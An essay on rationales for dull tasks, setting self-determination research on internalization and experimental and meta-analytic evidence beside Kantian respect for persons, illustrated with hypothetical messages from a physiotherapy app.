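# Giving reasons for a request: self-determination research, Kantian respect and AI explanations

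## What self-determination research and Kantian ethics each mean by giving someone reasons

A rationale is an explanation of why a task would be worth doing, given to the person who is asked to do it. Teachers give rationales for homework, doctors for medication, and managers for new procedures. Apps and chatbots now give them too, when they include a reason with a recommendation.

Self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, concerns how a rationale affects the person who hears it, specifically whether she merely complies or comes to value the task herself. Kantian ethics, the moral philosophy that descends from Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), concerns what the speaker owes the hearer. It holds that respecting people means addressing their reason instead of bypassing it. Experiments can settle the psychological question at least in part, but they cannot settle the Kantian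 one. A rationale that worked very well in a laboratory could still wrong the person who received it.

### Three needs and five kinds of motivation

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who founded self-determination theory, start from the claim that people have three basic psychological needs. Autonomy is the need to act willingly, so that one's actions feel like one's own. Competence is the need to feel capable, and relatedness is the need to feel connected to other people. *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* defines a need as something people innately require for growth and well-being, whether or not they consciously value it. Deci and Ryan hold that all three are necessary, so close relationships do not make up for a lack of autonomy.

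Autonomy in this sense differs from independence. Ryan and Deci (2022), in *Self-Determination Theory*, accept that people can be autonomously dependent on a partner, and by the same logic a patient can willingly rely on a physiotherapist.

Deci and Ryan sort motivation into kinds by how fully a person endorses their reason for acting, whereas many psychologists have treated it as a single quantity that varies only in amount. Running is a useful example because people run for reasons of all these kinds.

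| Kind of motivation | What moves the person | A runner with this motivation |
|---|---|---|
| External | A reward, a punishment or someone else's demand | Runs because her insurer gives a discount for logged kilometres |
| Introjected | Guilt, shame or pride | Runs because she would feel ashamed of missing a day |
| Identified | Her own acceptance that the activity is important to her | Runs because she wants a healthy heart |
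| Integrated | An accepted value that also fits her other values and her sense of who she is | Runs because keeping fit belongs to the active life she has chosen, along with how she eats and travels |
| Intrinsic | Interest or enjoyment | Runs because she likes running |

Only the runner who likes running has intrinsic motivation. The other four run as a means to something else, so their motivation is extrinsic. Deci and Ryan give more weight, though, to the distinction between introjected and identified motivation. External and introjected motivation are "controlled" because the runner feels pushed, by someone else or by herself. Identified, integrated and intrinsic motivation are "autonomous" because she acts willingly.

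Internalization is the process by which a person comes to treat an outside demand as her own. In introjection, that process stops partway, so she has taken in the demand without fully accepting it. Vansteenkiste, Aelterman and colleagues (2017), in *Fostering Personal Meaning and Self-relevance*, trace the word "introjection" to the Latin for throwing something inside. An introjected demand can still motivate people. Students who work out of guilt or pride put in effort and often persist, but the paper also cites studies that link introjection with anxiety, low mood and, over the longer term, dropping out. These correlations don't show how much the guilt itself causes those problems.

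People don't have to move through the scale in order. A person can identify with a task without ever having done it for a reward, and most of what people do has several kinds of motivation at once. According to Vansteenkiste and colleagues, some teachers do assume a progression, and apply pressure now in the hope that their students will come to value the work later. The psychologists know of no evidence that pressure turns into commitment by itself. Even someone who has fully internalized the value of an activity, and is wholly committed to it, can find it boring. Ryan and Deci point out that her motivation remains extrinsic, because she acts for what the activity brings.

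### Why a dull task needs internalization

For many useful tasks, the best anyone can hope for is that people are committed but bored. Vansteenkiste and colleagues begin with a teacher at a workshop who had concluded that pressure is the only option when assignments are boring. They offer internalization as an alternative.

A physiotherapy app might ask a user to do ten minutes of wrist exercises a day. The exercises are useful but dull, so she won't do them for enjoyment. Prizes or nagging may get her through the first week, but Deci and Ryan predict that behaviour that depends on outside rewards and threats will fade once these stop, and a patient at home exercises mostly unobserved. To keep going, she would need to see the exercises as important for her own purposes.

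A rationale can help with this, since she can hardly accept the value of a task if nobody has explained it and she cannot work it out herself. Deci and Ryan count understanding the rationale behind a demand as part of feeling competent to meet it. But a patient who understands the point of the exercises, feels able to do them and likes her physiotherapist may still do them only to please him, which is introjection. For fuller acceptance she also needs autonomy, meaning a chance to weigh the value freely, endorse it, and modify it where it does not suit her. Deci and Ryan (1987) describe a similar case in *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior*. Someone who follows a therapist's suggestion out of deference to authority is acting intentionally, they write, but to act autonomously she would first have to grasp the suggestion as her own solution.

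A reason can itself put pressure on the hearer. If she takes it as a judgement on her or an attempt to steer her, Vansteenkiste and colleagues expect much of the benefit of giving it to disappear. They also think it matters whose perspective the reason reflects. If a teacher justifies a lesson by explaining that the authorities impose the curriculum on teachers too, that reason is meaningful only from the teacher's perspective.

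When self-determination theorists recommend giving someone reasons, they mean connecting the task to goals she already has, in a way that leaves her room to disagree. They call a request made this way autonomy-supportive. It avoids pressuring words, acknowledges how the person feels about the task and offers some choice. Experiments beginning in the 1990s tested whether such requests work.

### The Formula of Humanity

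Kant starts from a principle of conduct, which he does not base on any finding about what motivates people. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he set out to identify the supreme principle of morality. He called it the categorical imperative, a command that binds all rational beings regardless of what they want. Of the several versions he gave, the Formula of Humanity matters most for reason-giving. It requires each of us to use humanity, in ourselves and in every other person, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means".

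"Humanity" here means a set of rational capacities, not the human species. An editorial note to the English translation distinguishes three predispositions that Kant found in human beings. Animality covers the instincts for survival, procreation and company. Personality is the capacity to give oneself moral laws and answer for keeping them. Humanity lies between the two and consists of the rational capacities to set ends (things a person aims at), to use means to them and to organise them into a whole. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, defines humanity as the capacity to determine ends through rational choice. This reading prevails among English-speaking Kantians, but Chaly argues in *Kant's Menschheit and Its Interpretations* that it is too narrow. A patient who decides she wants to play the cello again, and works out what her wrist will need for that, is exercising her humanity in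 this sense.

Kant allows people to use one another, as they do all day long, provided they do not treat one another merely as means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a taxi passenger, who uses the driver to get across town, just as a rider uses a horse, but must also treat him as someone with ends of his own. She does so if she behaves in a way he could rationally consent to, for instance by paying the agreed fare. Similarly, a company does nothing wrong simply by earning money from its app's users.

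Kant's example of treating someone merely as a means is a man in need of money who promises to repay a loan, knowing that he never will. Kant argues that the lender cannot agree to what the borrower is doing or share the end of the action. Korsgaard explains that the lender cannot agree because he does not know what the borrower is really proposing. She compares the lender to a machine, with the borrower asking which levers to pull to get the money out, and one of those levers is the lender's own reasoning. Lying therefore treats someone's reason as a tool, just as physical force treats their person as one.

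This is why offering reasons is not enough to satisfy a Kantian, since the borrower offered one too. The Kantian wants address to reason, in which the speaker tries to influence someone only by offering considerations that she can assess, answer and reject. Kantians disagree about exactly what that takes, but they agree that the formula requires more than not using people as mere means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* notes that Kant thinks it wrong to show contempt for someone even when one is not using that person at all. This respect also doesn't depend on merit, so a user who skips half her sessions has the same claim to it as one who never misses a day.

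Both traditions value "autonomy", but they mean different things by it. For Deci and Ryan, a person is autonomous to the extent that she endorses what she does and experiences it as her own, and they measure this partly by asking her. For Kant, a will is autonomous if it is subject only to laws it gives itself, and a person's feeling of freedom is no evidence that her will is autonomous.

### Three meanings of "explanation"

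Suppose the app has a button marked "Why?". A user who taps it could be after any of three answers.

She may want to know why the exercises are worth doing. Philosophers call a consideration that counts in favour of an action a normative reason, and a rationale is an attempt to state one. Or she may want to know why the app is asking her to do them. The answer to that is the operative reason, the consideration that actually led to the request, whether or not anyone mentions it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that favour an action from reasons that motivate it, using the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but a corrupt Chancellor might do so because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. If she then gave a speech about child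 obesity in which every sentence was true, her listeners would learn why the tax is worth having but not why she introduced it.

The third answer concerns how the system produced its output. It might mention a timer that fires at seven in the evening, a program that ranks messages by past results, or the computation by which a language model, a program trained to generate text, produced one sentence rather than another. With a human speaker, the question of what led her to speak seldom seems separate from the question of her motives, because what led her to speak was usually something she took to be a reason. With software the two questions can be separate, since a complete description of the computation might contain nothing that anyone would recognise as a reason for asking. Nor would the user learn from it whether the exercises do any good.

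### Five messages about wrist exercises

The app can make its request in several ways, and comparing five of them separates the issues. We can assume that the user's wrist has just come out of a cast and that the exercises do restore the movement it lost. The company that runs the app, the operator, chooses what she reads.

- Message A is a bare instruction: "Do your ten minutes of wrist exercises now."
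- Message B adds the true medical reason, along with pressure: "You must do your ten minutes of wrist exercises today. They bring back the movement your wrist lost in the cast. Your physiotherapist worked hard on this plan, and you would be letting her down."
- Message C has the same reason in a different manner: "Ten minutes of wrist exercises a day bring back the movement your wrist lost in the cast. They are boring, and you may well find them so. Whether you do them today is up to you." The operator sends it because the exercises have this benefit.
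- Message D has the tone of C and the same last two sentences, but it opens: "Ten minutes of wrist exercises a day halve your risk of breaking the wrist again." This is false, and the operator knows it.
- Message E also keeps the last two sentences of C. It opens: "Ten minutes of wrist exercises a day make it easier to open jars and turn keys." Every sentence is true. The operator tried several reasons on different groups of users and picked this one because it led to the most completed sessions. The operator also receives a payment for each completed session, which the message leaves out.

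Message B gives the user a good reason but invites her to act on guilt instead. A self-determination theorist would expect it to produce introjection at best, and would prefer C. Messages C, D and E are harder to rank because they look alike to the user: all three acknowledge the boredom and leave the choice to her. If those features and a plausible benefit are what motivate people, D and E should work about as well as C, at least until she learns the facts behind them. E may work better, since the operator selected it for how well it motivates. But the reason in D is false, and in E nobody has told her what the operator stands to gain from her choice. This leaves open whether a rationale that motivates well also respects the person who receives it.

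A second question is how the two standards apply when a machine writes the messages. Both developed from dealings between people, who may or may not mean what they say. A language model can write every user a new reason every evening, in fluent and considerate language, without a person writing any of it. The reason it states may have had no part in producing the request.

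## The experiments that tested whether a rationale helps people accept a dull task

Self-determination theorists expect message C from the physiotherapy app to do more good than message B, which gives the same reason but adds pressure. Three experiments published between 1994 and 2008 tested versions of that expectation. In each, researchers gave students a tedious task and varied what they heard or read beforehand. Only the earliest experiment varied the reason separately from the way it was given, so much of the argument depends on that experiment, in which students watched for dots of light.

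### Watching a screen for dots of light

*Facilitating Internalization* (Deci, Eghrari and colleagues, 1994) used a very dull task for that experiment. University students searched a computer screen for randomly appearing dots of light and pressed a key whenever they saw one.

Some students received a rationale for doing the dull task and others did not. Some heard an acknowledgement that they might find it boring. The wording stressed choice for some students and pressured others. Each of these three supports could be present or absent, so the instructions could take eight forms, from a pressuring demand with no rationale or acknowledgement to a request with all three supports.

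The rationale included the words "Doing this activity has been shown to be useful" and an explanation about concentration, with air traffic controllers as an example. This connected a seemingly pointless task to an ability that students might care about. For the design to work, students had to believe the reason, but it did not have to be true.

The researchers asked students how they felt about the task and also gave them a free-choice period, in which they recorded whether students returned to the task after the assigned work was over, without being asked. Deci had studied interesting activities in a similar way since the early 1970s. *Need Satisfaction and the Self-Regulation of Learning* (Deci, Ryan and Williams, 1996) reports that in that research, people who had been rewarded for an activity were less likely to return to it than people who had not. The dots-of-light task was hardly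 enjoyable, so a student who kept going had probably internalized some reason for doing it.

In *Supporting Students' Motivation, Engagement, and Learning During an Uninteresting Activity*, Jang (2008) found that a rationale by itself led students to rate the task as more important. But they reported little autonomy and engaged little with the task when the rationale was given in pressuring words and without any acknowledgement of boredom. Autonomy and engagement were both relatively high when the rationale was given in unpressuring words and with that acknowledgement.

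Later reviewers describe the results differently. Vansteenkiste and colleagues report that the more of the three supports students had, the more choice they felt, the more they valued the task and the more they persisted in the free-choice period. Assor, Kaplan and Roth (2002) instead describe a threshold. They say motivation rose significantly once students had at least two of the supports, and no support mattered more than the others. They call the outcome intrinsic motivation, but internalization seems a more likely explanation for such a boring task.

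On the threshold reading, any two supports are enough, so kind wording and an acknowledgement of boredom should work without a rationale. But Vansteenkiste and colleagues call a rationale a necessary condition for students to see an activity as important. Both claims can be true if students need some idea of the activity's value but can get it from any source. Vansteenkiste and colleagues accept that students can often work out this value on their own, and a student in a psychology laboratory might well guess that dots of light have something to do with attention.

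### Telling acceptance from guilt

Researchers cannot tell why someone continues a task in a free-choice period just from how long she spends on it. A student might carry on because she sees some value in the exercise, or because stopping would make her feel like a bad participant. Psychologists had already found that people who treat an activity as a test of their own worth sometimes keep at it unprompted, without reporting the interest or sense of choice that normally explains such persistence. Self-determination theorists say that these people have introjected the demand.

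Deci and colleagues looked for introjection by comparing students' persistence with their reports of the experience. In their paper, they distinguish only two kinds of internalization, introjection and "integration", and use "integration" to mean full acceptance in general.

Some invented figures illustrate the comparison. Four students in a supportive group continue for zero, one, three and five minutes, and rate the importance of the task at 2, 3, 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale. Those who value the task more persist longer, so the correlation is positive and acceptance is a natural explanation of their persistence. Four students in a pressured group continue for the same lengths of time but give ratings of 5, 4, 3 and 2. In this group, the student who keeps pressing the key for five minutes values the task least, so something other than acceptance must be keeping her there.

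The experiment produced both patterns. Deci, Ryan and Williams report that in the supportive conditions, students who persisted more also reported more choice, more enjoyment and a stronger sense that the task was important to them. In the more controlling conditions, students who persisted more reported less of all three. Vansteenkiste and colleagues put this more weakly, noting that only a minority of students in the unsupportive conditions carried on and describing their persistence as disconnected from how they felt about the task and how much they valued it.

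The method is ingenious, but it infers introjection from what students did not report, and none of the three self-reports concerned guilt or shame. A student who expected the experimenter to return and check on her might also persist without valuing the task, in which case her motivation would be external. A correlation across a group also cannot show which students acted from guilt.

The negative correlations are still a reason not to treat persistence as acceptance. If the physiotherapy company looks only at completed sessions, it cannot tell a user who exercises out of guilt over message B from one who wants to regain movement in her wrist.

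### A Chinese lesson for trainee teachers

In 2002 Johnmarshall Reeve, Hyungshim Jang and two colleagues reported an experiment that was closer to ordinary schoolwork than pressing a key at dots of light. They gave 140 trainee teachers a monotonous lesson in conversational Chinese. Some heard no reason for making an effort. Others heard that there would be a test, or that they had a duty to try. The rest heard that conversational Chinese could be useful to them as teachers. The researchers gave this last reason in inviting language and acknowledged that the lesson might be dull.

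These openings correspond to the kinds of extrinsic motivation in self-determination theory. A test is an outside pressure, an appeal to duty encourages introjection, and the useful skill was something a future teacher could identify with.

The researchers tested whether identification explained any extra effort. According to Jang, they measured identification by asking students how important the lesson seemed and how autonomous they felt while trying to learn. They treated both sets of answers as signs of a single underlying state in a statistical model, with one path from the rationale to identification and another from identification to effort. The results fitted the model. Students given the useful-skill rationale reported more effort than those without it, and in the model, their greater identification with the lesson accounted for the difference.

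The support is weaker than this suggests. In the model, the rationale explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in identification (an R squared of .07). The rest presumably came from what the students already thought about languages, teaching and taking part in experiments. The same team also found support for the model in a second study, although the rationale had no statistically significant effect on effort there. Both results are possible because a rationale can raise identification slightly, and students who identify more can try slightly harder, while the difference in effort between the groups is still too small to distinguish from chance.

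A more basic problem is that the students who heard about the useful skill got a different reason from the others and also heard it in a different manner, so either difference could explain any extra effort. Besides, "there will be a test" is hardly a rationale in the sense that matters here, because it gives students a reason to comply without explaining why Chinese is worth learning. The experiment is therefore evidence that a considerate explanation does more than a demand, but it doesn't show whether the same explanation would have failed if a brusque instructor had given it.

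### A statistics lesson and a rival explanation

Jang's 2008 experiment addressed two gaps in earlier research. Both studies of rationales that Jang built on had left open a question about how rationales work, and the study of the Chinese lesson had relied on students' own reports of their effort. In Jang's experiment, 136 undergraduates, again future teachers, had 20 minutes to study six pages on correlation from a statistics textbook. Jang deliberately kept the presentation monotonous. In a trial run, 32 other students rated the lesson 2.17 out of 7 for interest, on average.

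Every participant read an instruction to study the pages as they would any text for a college course. Jang randomly assigned about half of them to read a two-paragraph rationale as well. It explained that correlations help teachers spot relationships "that the naked eye might miss" and interpret research on new teaching methods. It also acknowledged that the lesson might not be much fun.

While the students worked, two raters in the corner of the room secretly scored each student's attention, effort and persistence, once for the first ten minutes and again for the last ten. The raters did not know which students had read the rationale. Afterwards the students filled in a questionnaire and took an unannounced test with seven questions about facts and seven about concepts.

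| Average score | Range | Without rationale | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived importance | 1–7 | 3.89 | 4.66 |
| Perceived autonomy | 1–7 | 4.28 | 4.87 |
| Engagement, first ten minutes | 1–7 | 5.44 | 5.86 |
| Engagement, last ten minutes | 1–7 | 3.70 | 4.72 |
| Conceptual questions | 0–7 | 5.27 | 5.87 |
| Factual questions | 0–7 | 5.70 | 6.07 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one for factual questions. Measured in standard deviations, the largest difference was in perceived importance, at 0.71. Engagement fell in both groups as the lesson went on, by 1.74 points among students without the rationale and 1.14 points among those with it.

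Jang had predicted that the rationale would improve understanding more than it improved rote learning, as earlier research on autonomous motivation suggested. The test scores are weak evidence for this. Students with the rationale did better on both kinds of question, by 0.60 points on concepts and 0.37 points on facts. Jang reports no test of whether the two gaps differ.

The experiment's main purpose was to find out why a rationale helps. Self-determination theorists answer that students come to identify with the task. The psychologist Carol Sansone and colleagues had a different explanation, based on their 1992 experiment. They asked people to copy out pages of random letters, and told some of them that doing so regularly was good for their health. Those people copied the letters in more varied ways. On Sansone's account, people with a good enough reason to get through a boring task look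 for ways to make it bearable, such as turning it into a game. They then engage with the task because they have made it more interesting, whether or not they identify with its purpose.

To compare the explanations, Jang asked students what they had done to make the lesson more interesting. Typical answers were setting a goal, drawing a diagram and pretending to teach the material to someone else. Students who had read the rationale reported more of these interest strategies, as Sansone's account predicts. Jang then tested three models, in which identification, interest strategies or both linked the rationale to engagement.

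All three models fitted the data about equally well, so Jang compared the two explanations within a single model that included both. Identification predicted engagement with a standardised coefficient of .32, so a student one standard deviation higher in identification would be about a third of a standard deviation higher in engagement. The coefficient for interest strategies was close to zero, at .02. Jang concluded that identification explained engagement, and that interest strategies had seemed to matter in earlier studies because people who identify with a task also tend to use them.

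This favours self-determination theory, but less strongly than the gap between .32 and .02 suggests. Identification and the use of interest strategies were strongly correlated, at .79, where 1 would make them indistinguishable. With so much overlap, a model has little information for separating their effects.

The timing is also a problem, because the students answered the questionnaire after the lesson, when the raters had already scored their engagement. A student who had just worked hard for 20 minutes may well have decided that the lesson was worthwhile. Her engagement would then have produced identification, which is the reverse of what the model assumes.

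Jang deliberately built the acknowledgement and the unpressuring language into the rationale, so the experiment did not test a rationale "in isolation", although Vansteenkiste and colleagues list it as one that did. The comparison group received neither the reason nor the acknowledgement. The rationale also ended by telling students that this was why they were being asked to "concentrate, persevere, and try hard", a request the comparison group did not read. Because the raters scored attention, persistence and effort, some of the difference in engagement may have come from students following a more explicit instruction.

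### What the reason adds and what the delivery adds

Jang proposes that identification needs both a rationale whose content lets the student see why the task is important and supportive delivery that lets her feel autonomous while she does it.

Jang acknowledges that the 2008 experiment did not test the second half of this proposal, because nobody in it received the rationale in a controlling way. The evidence for that half comes mainly from the dots-of-light experiment, where a rationale given with pressure raised importance but left autonomy low. Even that experiment fits the proposal imperfectly. If Assor and colleagues are right that any two supports were enough, then considerate delivery could replace a reason in sustaining persistence, which a strict division of labour between the reason and its delivery would not predict.

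A survey that Vansteenkiste and colleagues review offers some independent support. In 2013, Erika Patall and colleagues asked American high-school students about teaching practices such as explaining the point of the work, offering choices and considering students' perspectives. Students who reported more explanations valued their coursework more, even after the researchers adjusted for the other practices. They also felt more autonomous, but that link was no longer significant after the adjustment. This pattern is consistent with explanations helping students value the work while their sense of freedom depends on the rest of the teacher's manner, though a survey cannot establish cause and effect.

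The full combination has also worked outside the laboratory. In 2013 Savard and colleagues studied teenage girls with emotional and behavioural problems attending a tedious but important workshop on solving problems with other people. They randomly assigned some to an instructor who gave a rationale, offered choice and showed empathy. Compared with a control group, these girls found the workshop more valuable, felt less frustrated and thought the instructor more competent.

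Both parts of the mechanism depend on what the hearer perceives. Jang's instructions gave the rationale group no more actual choice than the comparison group, since everyone had the same six pages to study for the same 20 minutes. Yet students who read the rationale scored higher on a scale that measured, among other things, whether they had felt free and in control of what to do. That result is enough for a psychologist who wants to know what motivates people, but not for someone who cares whether the students really had a choice.

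The rationale told students that earlier participants in the lesson had reported becoming more reflective teachers. In describing how the rationale was developed, Jang cites statistics textbooks as the source of its content and reports a trial in which 35 students rated it 5.78 out of 7 for being convincing, but mentions no earlier participants who had made such a report. The claim may still have been true, but the proposed mechanism requires only that students believe it. Jang left to future research why people accept some rationales and find others "bogus, empty, or even manipulative".

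## How large the effect is and which reasons produce it

The rationale in Jang's statistics lesson raised perceived importance by 0.71 of a standard deviation, about twice the average across experiments of this kind. That average includes both reasons that help and reasons that hardly help, and people sometimes comply with a request even when the reason given is false or empty.

### The average over 23 experiments

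Steingut, Patall and Trimble (2017), in *The Effect of Rationale on Motivation and Performance Outcomes*, combined 23 experiments that compared people who received a rationale with people who did not. Because the experiments used different scales, Steingut and colleagues converted the results to d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small and a d of 0.5 medium. Ryan, Duineveld and Di Domenico (2023) later reviewed the meta-analyses of self-determination research, and their supplementary table, *Summary of Meta-Analyses Included*, lists the figures for rationales.

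| Outcome | d | Number of effects | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy | 0.40 | 4 | 320 |
| Task value | 0.33 | 18 | 1,700 |
| Engagement | 0.20 | 18 | 1,686 |
| Performance | 0.16 | 27 | 2,005 |
| Relatedness | 0.11 | 4 | 182 |
| Autonomous motivation | 0.08 | 13 | 1,293 |
| Controlled motivation | 0.05 | 3 | 300 |
| Perceived competence | −0.19 | 7 | 502 |

A d of 0.33 means that a typical person who received a rationale valued the task more than about 63 per cent of those who did not. For performance, the figure is 56 per cent. If rationales had no effect, both figures would be 50 per cent.

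Vansteenkiste and colleagues call the effects on autonomy and task value medium, which is a little generous for task value, at 0.33. The figure for autonomy is higher but much less certain, because it comes from only 320 people. If half of them received a rationale, the margin of error is roughly 0.22 either way, so the true effect could be from about 0.2 to 0.6.

On average, rationales had almost no effect on autonomous motivation, and with almost 1,300 participants the experiments would probably have detected a medium effect. This is a problem for self-determination theory, because rationales should raise autonomous motivation if they help people internalize a task. The effect may be so small because measures of autonomous motivation often count interest as well as personal importance, and a good reason can make wrist exercises seem important without making them more interesting.

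The negative effect on competence is also unexpected, since Deci and Ryan treat understanding the rationale for a demand as part of feeling able to meet it. Perhaps a student who learns that correlations matter for her career worries more about failing to understand them. Vansteenkiste and colleagues caution that few experiments measured competence, and a d of −0.19 from 502 people is barely distinguishable from zero.

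Programmes that offer more than a reason have done better on both outcomes. The same table includes a 2021 meta-analysis by Ntoumanis and colleagues of health programmes based on self-determination theory. By the end of these programmes, participants' autonomous motivation was 0.30 higher and their sense of competence 0.31 higher, in a unit almost identical to d. The programmes differed from the rationale experiments in many ways, including length, so the comparison cannot show which feature produced the larger effects. It does suggest that a well-chosen sentence in a physiotherapy app is unlikely to help as much as a physiotherapist.

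Offering people a choice has an effect of similar size to giving them a reason. Ryan and colleagues describe a 2008 meta-analysis by Patall and colleagues, which found that choice raised intrinsic motivation with an effect size of 0.30. The effect was strongest for choices irrelevant to the task, such as which colour pen to use or what music to exercise to.

### When a rationale helps more

The experiments' results varied more for some outcomes than for others. The table reports this variation as a statistic called Q, which should be about one less than the number of effects if all the experiments were measuring the same underlying effect. The expected value was 17 for both engagement and task value. Q was 20.08 for engagement, which is not far above that, and 28.02 for task value, which is slightly more variation than chance would usually produce. How much a rationale raises the value of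 a task therefore probably depends on the circumstances.

Vansteenkiste and colleagues report that, in the meta-analysis by Steingut and colleagues, a rationale raised task value and engagement more when the task was dull. It also raised engagement more when the speaker acknowledged people's negative feelings about the task, and there were signs of the same pattern for performance. Reasons that appealed to people's own values and aims had stronger effects on engagement, performance and autonomous motivation than controlling reasons did.

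The average effect on autonomous motivation may also be weak because the 0.08 combines reasons that theorists expect to help with reasons they expect to do little or even harm. But the meta-analysis compared whole experiments, and researchers who acknowledged boredom may also have written better reasons or chosen different tasks. These comparisons are therefore weaker evidence than random assignment within one experiment.

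Ryan and colleagues warn that meta-analyses can look more definitive than they are, and cite a dispute about rewards as an example. In the 1990s, two meta-analyses by Judy Cameron and her co-authors found no meaningful evidence that rewards undermine intrinsic motivation. In 1999, Deci and colleagues reanalysed the data, added missing studies and corrected what they identified as misclassified conditions and recording errors. They found that tangible rewards reduced free-choice persistence by 0.34. Ryan took part in that dispute, but the warning also applies to research on rationales. For instance, anyone who counts Jang's experiment as a test of a reason alone will attribute to the reason some of the effect of how it was delivered.

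### A message about social distancing in 89 countries

*A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) tested supportive and controlling messages on 25,718 people in 89 countries. Between April and September 2020, researchers randomly assigned participants to read a supportive message, a controlling message or no message. Both messages explained what social distancing was, why it mattered for public health and how to do it. The supportive message also acknowledged how hard changing daily life is, explained why distancing slows transmission and emphasised choice. The controlling message added shame and pressure, using words such as "should" and "must".

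The comparison is therefore like the one between messages C and B from the physiotherapy app. It does not isolate the effect of a rationale, because the supportive message also included acknowledgement and choice, and readers of the controlling message also learned why distancing mattered.

In a sample this large, even trivial differences are statistically significant. Before collecting data, the researchers therefore set a minimum effect size of d = 0.05, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.025 between the message people received and their answers. They counted an effect as meaningful only if its whole 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, lay beyond that minimum.

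Autonomous motivation was 0.10 points higher on a seven-point scale with the supportive message than with the controlling one, and chance alone would very rarely produce such a difference in so large a sample. But the researchers did not count the effect under the rule, because the confidence interval for the correlation ran from 0.021 to 0.046 and its lower end was below 0.025.

| Average score | Range | Controlling message | No message | Supportive message |
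|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous motivation | 1–7 | 6.01 | 5.96 | 6.09 |
| Controlled motivation | 1–7 | 4.68 | 4.34 | 4.58 |
| Defiance | 1–7 | 2.79 | 2.79 | 2.54 |
| Intention to keep distance, next week | 1–7 | 5.54 | 5.60 | 5.56 |
| Intention to keep distance, next six months | 0–24 weeks | 17.61 | 17.56 | 17.37 |

The effect on defiance did pass the test. The researchers measured defiance with statements such as one saying that the recommendations "feel like an intrusion". People who read the supportive message scored a quarter of a point lower than those who read the controlling one, and the confidence interval for the correlation ran from −0.076 to −0.052. The effect is small, as are those of most health campaigns. The researchers cite a meta-analysis of such campaigns in which the average correlation was 0.09, and only 0.03 for campaigns against smoking.

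The controlling message also raised controlled motivation (distancing out of guilt or fear of disapproval) compared with no message, and the average for the supportive message was almost as high. The main analysis did not compare the supportive message with no message, and the no-message group answered slightly different questions because they had not read an article. Still, the averages suggest that even a considerate request can make people feel somewhat guilty about refusing.

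Neither message meaningfully changed people's intentions. The researchers suggest that most participants already agreed with the advice, which would leave little room for improvement. Many came from university subject pools or the researchers' own networks, and participants' average autonomous motivation was about 6 out of 7. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how the messages would affect people who resist distancing.

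High agreement is a better explanation for some results than for others. Intentions averaged about 5.6 out of 7 for the following week and about 17.5 weeks out of 24 for the following six months, so both could have risen. The researchers also point out that participants had already seen hundreds or even thousands of messages about distancing. Participants may have learned nothing new from another message that took about two minutes to read.

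An exploratory analysis supports this second explanation. It covered 1,981 people who took part within 30 days of their country tightening restrictions, when the advice was newer. Among them, the supportive message raised autonomous motivation by 0.24 points and lowered defiance by 0.74 points compared with the controlling message. The controlling message also raised defiance by 0.42 points compared with no message, which it did not do in the full sample. Intentions still did not change, but here a ceiling effect is a convincing explanation, since intentions for the next week were already estimated at 6.44 out of 7 after the controlling message.

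Another, simpler reason why the full experiment found no effect on intentions is that its message changed motivation too little. Each additional point of autonomous motivation was associated with 0.58 points more intention to keep distance the following week. Even if motivation caused all of that difference, a message that raised motivation by 0.10 points would raise intention by only about 0.06 points, or roughly 0.04 of a standard deviation, which is below the researchers' own threshold.

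### Health, appearance and other contents

Vansteenkiste and colleagues review several experiments on which reasons people find personally meaningful.

A reason can be too vague. In a 2004 experiment, pupils in a physical education class were told that tae bo, a fitness routine based on martial arts, was "important for their future". Compared with pupils who did not hear this, they reported more introjected motivation but did not internalize the activity. The reviewers suggest that the statement made pupils anxious and guilty about not trying, without showing them what tae bo was good for. This comparison alone does not show that a specific reason would have worked.

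Other experiments varied the goal that a task serves. In self-determination theory, intrinsic goals include health, personal growth, close relationships and contributing to the community, while extrinsic goals include wealth, good looks, power and status. These terms describe what people hope to gain, which is different from whether their motivation is intrinsic or extrinsic. Someone who runs to keep their heart healthy has an intrinsic goal but extrinsic motivation.

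In three experiments published in 2005, researchers gave 11- and 12-year-olds, including children with obesity, a text to read during an ordinary lesson. They told some children that learning about the subject was important for their health, and others that it was important for looking attractive. Children given the health reason were more involved, reported more autonomous motivation and understood the text better, but did no better on rote learning. The effect was still significant in a test four weeks later.

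An obese child can hear a remark about becoming attractive as an insult, so the appearance reason may have done worse than the health reason partly because it hurt feelings, and not only because it pointed to an extrinsic goal. Hurt feelings are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, since experiments with older students, using other texts and goals such as personal development and money, had similar results.

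Adding a second reason can also backfire. In another experiment, some participants heard that reading about recycling would save them money, some heard that it would help the community, and others heard both reasons. Those who heard both were less involved and performed worse than those who heard only about the community. Vansteenkiste and colleagues conclude that a task can seem more useful without seeming more personally meaningful. Because the added reason concerned money, the experiment does not show that two good reasons are generally worse than one. It does give some reason to be cautious about adding an insurance discount to the physiotherapy app's message about regaining movement.

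The evidence on behaviour is less encouraging. Ryan and colleagues mention an unpublished 2005 dissertation in which Osbaldiston rated programmes promoting environmentally responsible behaviour by how much they relied on incentives, guilt or the value of the behaviour. None of the ratings predicted the programmes' results (correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.02). Such ratings are a crude way to compare programmes that differ in many other respects. But the reading experiments measured learning over a few weeks at most, so they cannot establish that appeals to intrinsic goals would change habits for longer.

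We don't yet know whether a reason must also be new. Vansteenkiste and colleagues suspect that familiar reasons irritate people, but they knew of no experiment that had tested this directly. This would fit the weak effects of one more message about social distancing in the summer of 2020. If they are right, an app that gives the same reason every evening could irritate its users, even if the reason is good.

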